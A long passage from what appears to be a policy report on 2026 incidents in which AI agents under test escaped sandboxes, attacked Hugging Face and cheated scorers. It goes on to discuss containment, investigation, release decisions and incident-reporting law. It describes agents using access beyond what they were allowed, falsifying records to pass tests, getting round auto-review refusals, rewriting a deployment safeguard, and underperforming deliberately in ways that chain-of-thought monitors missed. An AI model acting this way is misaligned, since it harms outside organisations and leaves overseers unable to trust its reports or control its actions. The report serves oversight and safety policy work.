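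An approval should also lapse when events contradict its assumptions. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the security argument for an AI system. It concerns models in public use, but the definition would suit tests too. OpenAI's tests assumed that agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate. Under this definition, the first message that staff saw in May would have counted as an incident, even though nobody outside had suffered harm.

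Evaluators run capability tests to learn how dangerous a model is, but they need to know how dangerous it is to decide how tightly to contain it during the tests. They can reduce this problem by starting with the strictest conditions and relaxing them only as results come in. They can also test early versions during training, so that they see a jump in ability before the final model has access to anything important. Both approaches take time, and neither helps much if a model's score is misleading.

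### What out-of-bounds behaviour does to a score

An agent may pass a test without having the skill it measures if it cheats, for example by looking up an answer or tampering with the scorer. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an automated summary of a METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. If a model passed 50 of 100 such tasks at that rate, 8 of the passes would be suspect. The model might have been able to pass some of those 8 honestly, so its true score would lie between 42 and 50.

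A failing score can be just as misleading. An OpenAI agent that ran out of budget during the attack on Hugging Face would have scored zero on ExploitGym. A developer that looked only at the score would have recorded that the agent had no hacking ability, even though it had helped take over another company's servers.

False passes make a model look more dangerous than it is and may lead a developer to restrict it needlessly, while hidden ability could lead to a release with weak protection. A false pass can also hide a different ability, since an agent that finds an unknown flaw in the test's infrastructure may be a better hacker than one that solves the assigned task.

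Agents can also spoil one another's results. On 19 July, an agent took over the connection points through which other agents reached their challenge, so nobody could be sure that those agents were still attacking the intended target. When agents share methods on a message board, their scores partly measure what the group knows, so they don't show what one agent could do alone.

Evaluators could deal with much of this by reporting out-of-bounds runs separately. In a hypothetical test of 100 runs, a model passes 60, 10 of them by forbidden routes, and fails 40, including 5 that a monitor stopped. It passed 50 runs within the rules, and it might also have passed the 10 forbidden-route runs and the 5 stopped runs that way, so its success rate within the rules is between 50% and 65%. The usual score of 60% hides both this uncertainty and the 15 runs that may matter most for safety. Evaluators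 should read the transcripts of those runs to see what else the agents could do.

Safer test designs also affect scores. Raftari recommends giving agents an approved way to report that they are stuck and stop. This should make them less likely to look for forbidden ways to finish a task, but some agents might give up on tasks they could have solved. Raftari predicts that the loss on solvable tasks would be too small to matter in practice, and proposes an experiment to test this. Until someone runs it, evaluators could compare results with and without the reporting option in a fully disconnected environment.

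### The comparison with biological laboratories

The title of *OpenAI's Lab Leak* compares AI testing to biological research. Biologists also study dangerous things to protect people from them, and they have long experience of containment. They sort their work into four biosafety levels, based on how harmful and infectious an organism is and what they plan to do with it. Work with a strain of bacteria that doesn't make healthy people ill requires little more than good practice on an open bench, while work with Ebola virus requires sealed rooms, filtered air and protective suits with their own air supply.

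AI evaluators could adopt laboratories' main principle of setting the level of containment according to the hazard before work begins. Laboratories also often have a committee that can refuse an experiment. A similar committee would give AI developers a formal way to consider not running a test.

Dangerous material can also escape a laboratory through its supporting services. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near the Pirbright research site in England. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from damaged drains that carried waste from two organisations' laboratories. The laboratories relied on shared drains that nobody had properly checked, much as OpenAI relied on its package service.

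Unlike a virus, an agent may study its surroundings, look for gaps in its containment, try many routes and tell other agents what it finds. Rules designed for accidental leaks are therefore too weak, and containment for agents has to resemble security against an intelligent intruder. Biologists also usually know roughly how dangerous an organism is before they choose a room for it, whereas evaluators are often still trying to find out how dangerous an agent is.

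Testing AI has some advantages over experimenting with pathogens. An operator can shut down thousands of runs within hours, restore damaged machines from copies and replace stolen passwords, but nobody can recall an infection once it has spread. An operator can also repeat a test with only one condition changed. These advantages depend on noticing the problem in time, which most of the operators failed to do in 2026.

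### Investigation by outsiders

When an agent does something harmful, the action alone doesn't reveal the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for "model forensics", the study of why a model acted as it did, because researchers who examined alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. In 2026, however, Anthropic had to withdraw a benign explanation of its own incidents.

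Outside investigators are useful because companies have reasons to prefer a reassuring explanation. Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find incidents it had missed. Anthropic found its fourth incident only while it was preparing for METR's review.

In July, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. As The Decoder reports, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper investigations, it would also like developers to retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a shorter one first to establish the basic facts.

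METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI, a fixed list of questions and no access to the main model. Anthropic has agreed to much broader terms. METR's investigation there will last eight weeks, with an option to extend it, and can cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. AISI has also said it intends to have METR review its own incident.

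METR is therefore examining three organisations with which it also works in other ways. It published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before that model took part in the July attack. The evaluation gave METR useful knowledge of the model, but METR is now investigating behaviour that its own evaluation might have been expected to detect. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when a field has only one or two capable investigators.

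Access also depends on each company's consent. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see. The letter also quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. An investigation limited to one week in July could not test that statement.

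Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body to do this work. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. It can demand evidence and hire outside experts, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena would limit AI investigations to incidents that meet clear criteria and protect some confidential information.

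One good objection is that investigators would see trade secrets and attack methods that work, and a detailed public report could help criminals. Another is that companies might write less down if they expected outsiders to read it. Air accident investigators have faced similar problems. A body with legal powers could keep sensitive details out of its public reports, and its findings would be more credible than those of investigators who need the company's permission to return.

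Unlike an air crash, however, an agent going out of bounds in a test may be known only to the test's operator. Investigators who waited for serious harm to outsiders would have had no reason to visit OpenAI in May or June, even though its staff had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Investigating a few of these near misses each year would cost much less than examining another attack on the scale of July's, and the findings could arrive in time to prevent one.

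## What do the incidents imply for using and releasing models?

In July's tests, OpenAI's models ran without most of the protections they have in public products. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already in public use. How much its customers should worry depends on how much of the behaviour remains when those protections are on.

### What the product's protections changed

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It ran the evaluation with the short, generic system prompts it uses for research models, and again with the supporting software and system prompt of a public product, which encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the product setup could reduce such attacks to less than 1% of their rate with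 the research prompts.

OpenAI also tested auto-review, a feature of its coding product Codex. Before a command that needs extra permissions runs, a second model checks it, then blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI gave that model records from the Hugging Face attack, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

OpenAI leaves out much of what readers need to judge these results. It does not give the original rate of attacks, the number of runs or the models it tested. Its technical report attributes the hundredfold fall to ChatGPT's software in one place and to Codex's in another. For auto-review, OpenAI does not say how many records it used or how often the reviewer flags harmless actions.

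Old records also can't show how an agent would have reacted to being blocked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a more capable model released in September, describes a separate test of this, using simulated office tasks in which auto-review had just refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, usually by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

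OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believes its production safeguards "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". This is plausible, partly because its classifiers would have blocked the hacking test, but it is less reassuring about other work. The agent that tried to misuse the package service on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, a task that a classifier screening for hacking requests would not be expected to block.

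### What a hundredfold cut leaves

The system card gives some idea of how high the original rate can be. OpenAI added a second flag to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in a nearby service that the agent was not supposed to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. One hundredth of that rate is about 0.55%, or one run in 180.

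Ordinary tasks give a model far less reason to attack an outsider than the tests did, but there are far more of them. Suppose an unprotected model would attack an outsider in one of every 100,000 ordinary tasks, and protections cut that rate a hundredfold, to one in 10 million. If customers ran 100 million tasks a month, the developer should still expect about ten attacks a month. If the original rate were ten times higher, the same protections would leave about 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

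Product instructions also reduce some harms more than others. OpenAI ran deliberately difficult office tasks with and without the policy that tells its deployed agents when to ask for the user's approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Unauthorised transactions fell by about four fifths, but data leaks fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had an overall rate of 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. Its rate without the policy was lower than Sol's with it, which suggests that changing the model can reduce harm more than a better prompt can.

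OpenAI's standard prompts also apply only in its own products. A business can run the same model in its own software with its own instructions, and if it writes them badly, it may get little of the hundredfold benefit.

### Agents in ordinary use

In its incident report, AISI says there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". It also cautions that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

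The statement has some weight, because the public was using GPT-5.6 Sol throughout July. If the finished product had often attacked outsiders, somebody would probably have noticed. But a rare attack could easily go unreported. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached about its own incidents had not noticed them. Developers, rather than AISI, also hold most records of what customers' agents do.

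Smaller breaches seem to occur in everyday work. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's simulation of how its own staff use Codex. The company took 54,218 past tasks, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce a new one. The models used the product's software and system prompt, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

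GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 level 3 flags, about one per 740 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received 34, about one per 1,600. Neither received a level 4 flag, which marks actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

In one of the flagged runs, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. The model took a secret token from the running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that allowed only approved code to go live, because the user had asked for an emergency change. Like the July agents, but on a much smaller scale, it tried to finish its task by using access that nobody had offered. GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more for searching for credentials.

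The simulation is fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the genuine record from a pair chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between the models remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks. OpenAI's engineers also use Codex differently from its customers, so the company treats the figures mainly as a guide to internal risk.

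Users' complaints also describe agents in ordinary use, but they don't show how often incidents occur. Since releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has monitored all public use of the model that involves tools. If it published how many tasks the monitor stopped, and how many of those stops were justified, outsiders would no longer have to rely on simulations to estimate the frequency.

### Why release is too late for the only check

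A check before release would not have covered the internal research model, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The earliest warnings came in May, while the model was still in training. OpenAI also did not intend to release the third model, which broke into the company's cloud systems on 19 July. That model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

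Internal use is also dangerous, because a developer's staff often run models with fewer restraints and close to the company's code, passwords and other models. AISI concludes from the summer's incidents that harm can come from agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" as well as from people who misuse public products.

An unreleased model can also influence a public one, because developers sometimes use one model as a "teacher" and train another on its outputs. OpenAI now plans to test the alignment of internal models that it uses as teachers.

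A developer therefore has at least four decisions to make, each with its own risks.

| Decision | Main risk | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Rewards strengthen cheating and probing | How often agents do either during the run, with a level set in advance at which training stops |
| Use internally | Agents reach company code, passwords and other models | Alignment tests of this version, a restricted trial, and monitoring that can stop a task |
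| Give to partners | A less restrained model runs on systems the developer doesn't control | Checks of the partner's containment and monitoring, and written limits for the agent |
| Release | Rare failures multiply, and some users get past the protections | Tests of both the bare model and the finished product, and incident rates from internal use |

OpenAI's training records already contained the evidence for the first decision, but the company measured the rise in probing only after the attack. It now says it will set severity thresholds for training runs, and that crossing some of them would trigger immediate containment.

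Developers need to decide on partner access separately, because partners often receive a version with protections removed. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off, and Anthropic's incidents began in environments that a contractor had built. A developer can test its own product thoroughly and still know little about what happens in a partner's environment.

### What OpenAI did with its models

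When OpenAI shut down the internal research model in late July, it also locked the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model in its family and stopped training and using models derived from that family. It moved the family's saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It did not find the last version still in use until 29 July. A developer with a complete list of each model's copies and descendants could shut a model down faster, so keeping one would be a sensible condition for internal use.

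OpenAI also slowed the training of other models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

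GPT-6 Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, but its hacking ability raised a separate concern. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its risk scale. According to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

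In the 27 days between the first warning and the release, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and required it to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. Staff then used it under restrictions for a period before they could use it widely as a coding agent. At launch, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later.

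The evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra was mixed. It never attacked the planted service in the test that GPT-5.6 Sol had often failed, and OpenAI had not trained it on that test. But the system card also reports that AISI's simulations produced out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs, falling to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. A model can therefore pass every run of a test based on one incident and still fail some runs of a test based on another. OpenAI says its own result is limited evidence about other tasks.

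Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of the model and found that it falsified far less data than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated research task. Apollo still concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

Monitoring was also weaker. OpenAI told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. Monitors that also check an agent's actions do much better against open attacks. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack the planted service, such a monitor caught it every time. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch because it can look like an honest mistake.

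OpenAI modelled the public product's monitoring on its internal system. METR and Redwood Research reported new vulnerabilities in that internal system on 22 October, seven weeks after the release. OpenAI had some reason to believe that the product was safe enough with its restraints, but its evidence did not establish that the model would stay within its limits without them, and it released the model before it had this outside check.

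### What the developers' own rules cover

Large developers publish frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, models at the High level need such safeguards before deployment, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, with advice from an internal group of safety leaders.

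OpenAI's rating of an unreleased model therefore matters a great deal. One of the two ways a model can reach the Critical level in hacking is by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The July attack seems close to this. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that "successfully attack hardened production environments" without human direction. Platformer reported soon afterwards that AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level.

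OpenAI nevertheless calls GPT-6 Astra the first model it has designated as Critical. One could defend this by noting that the framework rates a single model, whereas in July hundreds of agents with very large budgets pooled their work. But if a group of agents can do what one agent cannot, a rating that ignores groups will come too late for a developer that runs thousands of agents.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, credits the framework with addressing misalignment in models used only internally. The commentary objects that only the hacking category triggers the safeguards against such misalignment, and that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The events of May support the first objection because they began in office and science tasks, where a rule triggered by hacking ability would not have required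 anyone to act.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, fits the incidents better. Its definition of loss of control includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer", as the July agents did. It says risk assessment "may" take place during development, so it permits an early check but doesn't require one.

OpenAI is now rewriting the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In February 2026, five months before the July incidents, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it.

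### The costs of waiting

Anthropic withdrew the promise on the grounds that a pause by one developer does little good if the others carry on. This argument is stronger against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and in early September it still released the most capable model it had made widely available.

Delay and extra protection are expensive, however. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it watches. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI also warns that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In OpenAI's own products, the user can review the paused action, but in software that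 other companies have built on the model, the task stops.

Defenders have the strongest case for early access. Hugging Face could not use leading commercial models to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked its requests. In supervised tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and OpenAI had it write reports and patches for the makers. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including freely downloadable ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so every month that defenders have such a model first is valuable. Staged access is meant to give them that time, but it means giving a less restrained model to people outside the company, which is one of the conditions under which the July incidents happened.

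A product with safeguards can also arguably be safe even if the model without them is not. GPT-5.6 Sol is the best example, since it attacked outsiders in tests while the public used a version with safeguards and no known attacks of that kind. But this argument applies only to people who use that version, not to staff who run the model without safeguards, partners who test it with safeguards off, or a thief who copies its weights.

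Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than aim for a delay of a fixed length. Axios adds that there is no guarantee they will, given market pressure. A developer could make it easier to check whether it is taking enough time by publishing, before each stage, the results that would make it stop.

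## What do laws require when a test affects outsiders?

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require AI developers to keep a working off switch. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, cites the attack as a reason for the bill, though the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

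### The Kill Switch Act

Large developers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. They would have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, and the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records. A violation could cost a developer up to $2 million a day, and ignoring an emergency order could cost ten times that.

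An event counts as a covered incident if a model sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, also counts. The attack fits this last description fairly well, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to study the scorer in order to deceive it.

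However, all four must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, so a government lawyer could argue that the red-teaming ended when the agents left that environment and reached the internet. OpenAI would have the better argument, because the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled, and the agents were still working on ExploitGym tasks when they attacked Hugging Face.

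The bill also applies only to developers that offer their technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI had not offered the internal research model to anyone outside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but if the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model released in 2026 could not qualify before 2027. The department could settle how the test applies when it writes the detailed rules.

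The exclusion for testing also limits the shutdown power, because the department can issue an emergency order only after a covered incident. In any case, OpenAI could already stop its agents in July, but no one there understood that it needed to.

The sponsors did not write the exclusion with this attack in mind. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Evaluators often provoke bad behaviour on purpose, so an exclusion makes sense when the effects stay inside the test.

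In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who was elected House Democratic caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Rules already on the books

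California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's similar law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), takes effect a year later, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and published a voluntary code of practice in 2025 that sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act.

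| Rules | In force in July 2026? | Exception for testing | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Same as California's | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but without fines for these developers until 2 August | Research, testing and development before a model goes on the market | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
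| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed it | None of its own | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Same as the AI Act |

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" almost identically. Two of the four categories require death or bodily injury caused by either a loss of control or interference with a model's weights. A third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The listed causes of such harm include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. The July agents did both, but the harm they caused was far below these thresholds.

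The remaining category requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for testing is narrower than in the Kill Switch Act and probably would not apply, because OpenAI had designed the ExploitGym runs to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. California could argue that agents that falsified their records to fool the scorer had caused a reportable incident. OpenAI could reply that a scorer is not a safety control, and that a few false test results did not make a catastrophe more likely.

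Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack, which is probably right for the intrusion itself. But Booth overlooks the lower thresholds for injuries when describing both state laws as applying only if an incident risks mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI told Booth that under such a high bar "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

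SB 53 applies to unreleased models. Large developers must send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Their published safety frameworks must cover models that bypass oversight, and the developers must follow those frameworks. A state lawyer might find it easier to show that OpenAI had broken its own framework than that it had failed to report an incident.

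The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report in California. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the state's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymised. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself.

New York's legislature had first passed a broader definition. Alex Bores, the state representative who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the original version would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

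### Europe's broader category

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Stolen code and passwords do not fit easily into this list. They fit better under the code of practice, which gives developers five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", expressly including cyberattacks, after they become aware that their model was involved. OpenAI signed the code in 2025.

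OpenAI could still object that the code only helps companies comply with the Act and cannot widen the Act's definition. It could also rely on the exclusion for work before a model goes on the market, which would probably cover the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. The other 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product, so the exclusion is harder to apply to them, assuming OpenAI also sold Sol in Europe. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, which may be enough to make the breach reportable.

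The Act's exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which means planned trials outside a laboratory. It is unclear whether the term also covers a laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident.

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were involved and told the public the next day, sooner than any of these deadlines would have required. A reporting duty would have made more difference to Google. Irregular says it notified developers in late July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired in mid-August, but Google did not confirm its incident until 18 September.

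### Two bills that would reach further

A month before the Kill Switch Act, Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House. It would give developers of models designated by the Commerce Department seven days to report behaviour such as evading oversight, bypassing safeguards or obtaining unauthorised access. The bill excludes behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in such use. It also covers near misses, where serious harm was likely and only luck or someone outside the company prevented it.

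If this bill had been law and covered OpenAI's models, the company would probably have had to report before the attack. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due by 4 July, a week before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and one on what staff noticed in late May would have been due earlier. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing, and the company's leaders might then have understood it, though a report alone would not have stopped the attack.

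The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, does not require an injury. It lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but does not define the term. OpenAI lost control in the narrow sense but not in the strong one, so whether its case qualifies would depend on how the term is defined. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would instead let states keep stricter rules, but according to Broadband Breakfast, no new bill text has followed.

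### Computer crime without a person who chose the target

Hacking laws were written with people in mind. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised.

Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway. If an employee had written this, it would be strong evidence of guilt. But software is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. A company's criminal intent normally has to come from the people who act for it, and neither OpenAI's report nor METR's contains any sign that a person wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

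Under the British act, the intent need not concern any particular computer, so someone who releases a program to break into whatever it finds can be guilty without knowing which computers it will attack. OpenAI had authorised attacks only on its test targets, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody expected the agents to go further and meant them to, or at least accepted that they would.

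The decision on 27 June to let the run continue looks more like carelessness. It also concerned OpenAI's own network, and the July attack came from later runs. The US statute punishes reckless damage only when it follows intentional unauthorised access, so prosecutors would still have to prove that someone intended the access. If they can't find a guilty person, an AI agent's intrusion may not be a crime, even though the same intrusion by a human hacker would be.

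Civil law offers victims more, because a negligence claim does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and so caused foreseeable harm. It could point to the missing monitoring, the alerts that staff misjudged and the earlier experiments in which models cheated. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that "whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next."

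Courts might not go that far. Evaluators routinely remove classifiers to measure capability, and OpenAI would argue that it had replaced them with a sandbox it reasonably trusted. Many American courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and much of Hugging Face's known loss was the cost of investigating and rebuilding. OpenAI could try to reduce any damages by pointing to flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

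There is no public sign of a lawsuit by Hugging Face or its users over the intrusion. A suit could let a court decide what care a developer owes outsiders during a test. A private settlement would leave that question open.

### Official inquiries

State officials have turned to consumer law. In early August, Alabama joined a 15-state demand that OpenAI preserve its records (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). The states also told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena for documents and data to determine whether OpenAI broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam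 Altman*).

Under this approach, Alabama would not need to find a person who meant to hack Hugging Face. But it would need to connect the attack to consumers in the state, for example by showing that OpenAI had misled them about the safety of its products. The subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that OpenAI broke any law.

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but no charges are publicly known. Senator Blumenthal has sent OpenAI written questions, which the company can decline to answer unless a committee issues a subpoena. The Australian government is investigating a separate incident involving its health portals. In Britain, AISI staff briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day they discovered their own incident, according to Out-Law.

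### Should developers have to report serious test incidents?

The case for a legal duty to notify is strongest for victims. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and an organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't replace its stolen passwords. Other developers also need warnings, since the same contractor's faults contributed to incidents at three companies. Bores wrote that he was glad OpenAI had disclosed the attack, but that "the law shouldn't give them a choice" about disclosing it.

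However, most of these rules would help regulators more than victims, because they require reports to go to a government office and stay confidential. Data-breach laws often require notice to the people affected, but the duty usually falls on whoever held the data, here Hugging Face, the company that was attacked. A reporting law for tests would therefore need a separate duty to tell the affected organisation.

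Opponents of a broad reporting duty can argue that it might produce too many reports. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites an AISI study in which five leading models tried to cheat in 8% to 14% of hacking tests. At those rates, a developer that ran 10,000 similar tests would have 800 to 1,400 attempts to assess, most of them harmless to outsiders. Regulators could miss the serious ones, and developers might run fewer tests to avoid the paperwork.

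A narrower reporting trigger would avoid many of these problems. A law could require a report whenever an agent gained unauthorised access to an outsider's system, whatever the purpose of the run, and leave the developer to handle failed attempts inside the sandbox. That would cover the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta intrusions but not the warnings of May and June, so the law would need a second trigger for agents that get past a containment barrier without being told to.

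The concern that penalties would discourage disclosure is more serious, because developers hold most of the evidence. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a company doesn't have to report incidents in transcripts it hasn't searched. Heavy fines for reported incidents would give companies another reason not to search. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old records, which nobody had required it to do.

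The AI Incident Reporting Act is meant to solve this by barring courts and governments from using a report against the developer that filed it. A victim could still sue with evidence obtained elsewhere, and the government could still use the report to deal with a danger. A developer that fails to report could be fined up to $2 million a day. But a regulator might learn from a report that a company's containment was reckless and be unable to use that information against the company.

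Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that legal pressure silences companies. OpenAI published its technical report two days after Alabama announced the subpoena, and it disclosed ten more incidents over the next two months. But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny, and a company whose incident is still secret has more to lose by coming forward. A law that protected prompt reports and punished concealment would give such a company a reason to disclose. The law would also have to require the company to keep and search its test records, or the company could avoid the duty to report by not looking for incidents.

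## How far do the incidents support fears of catastrophe?

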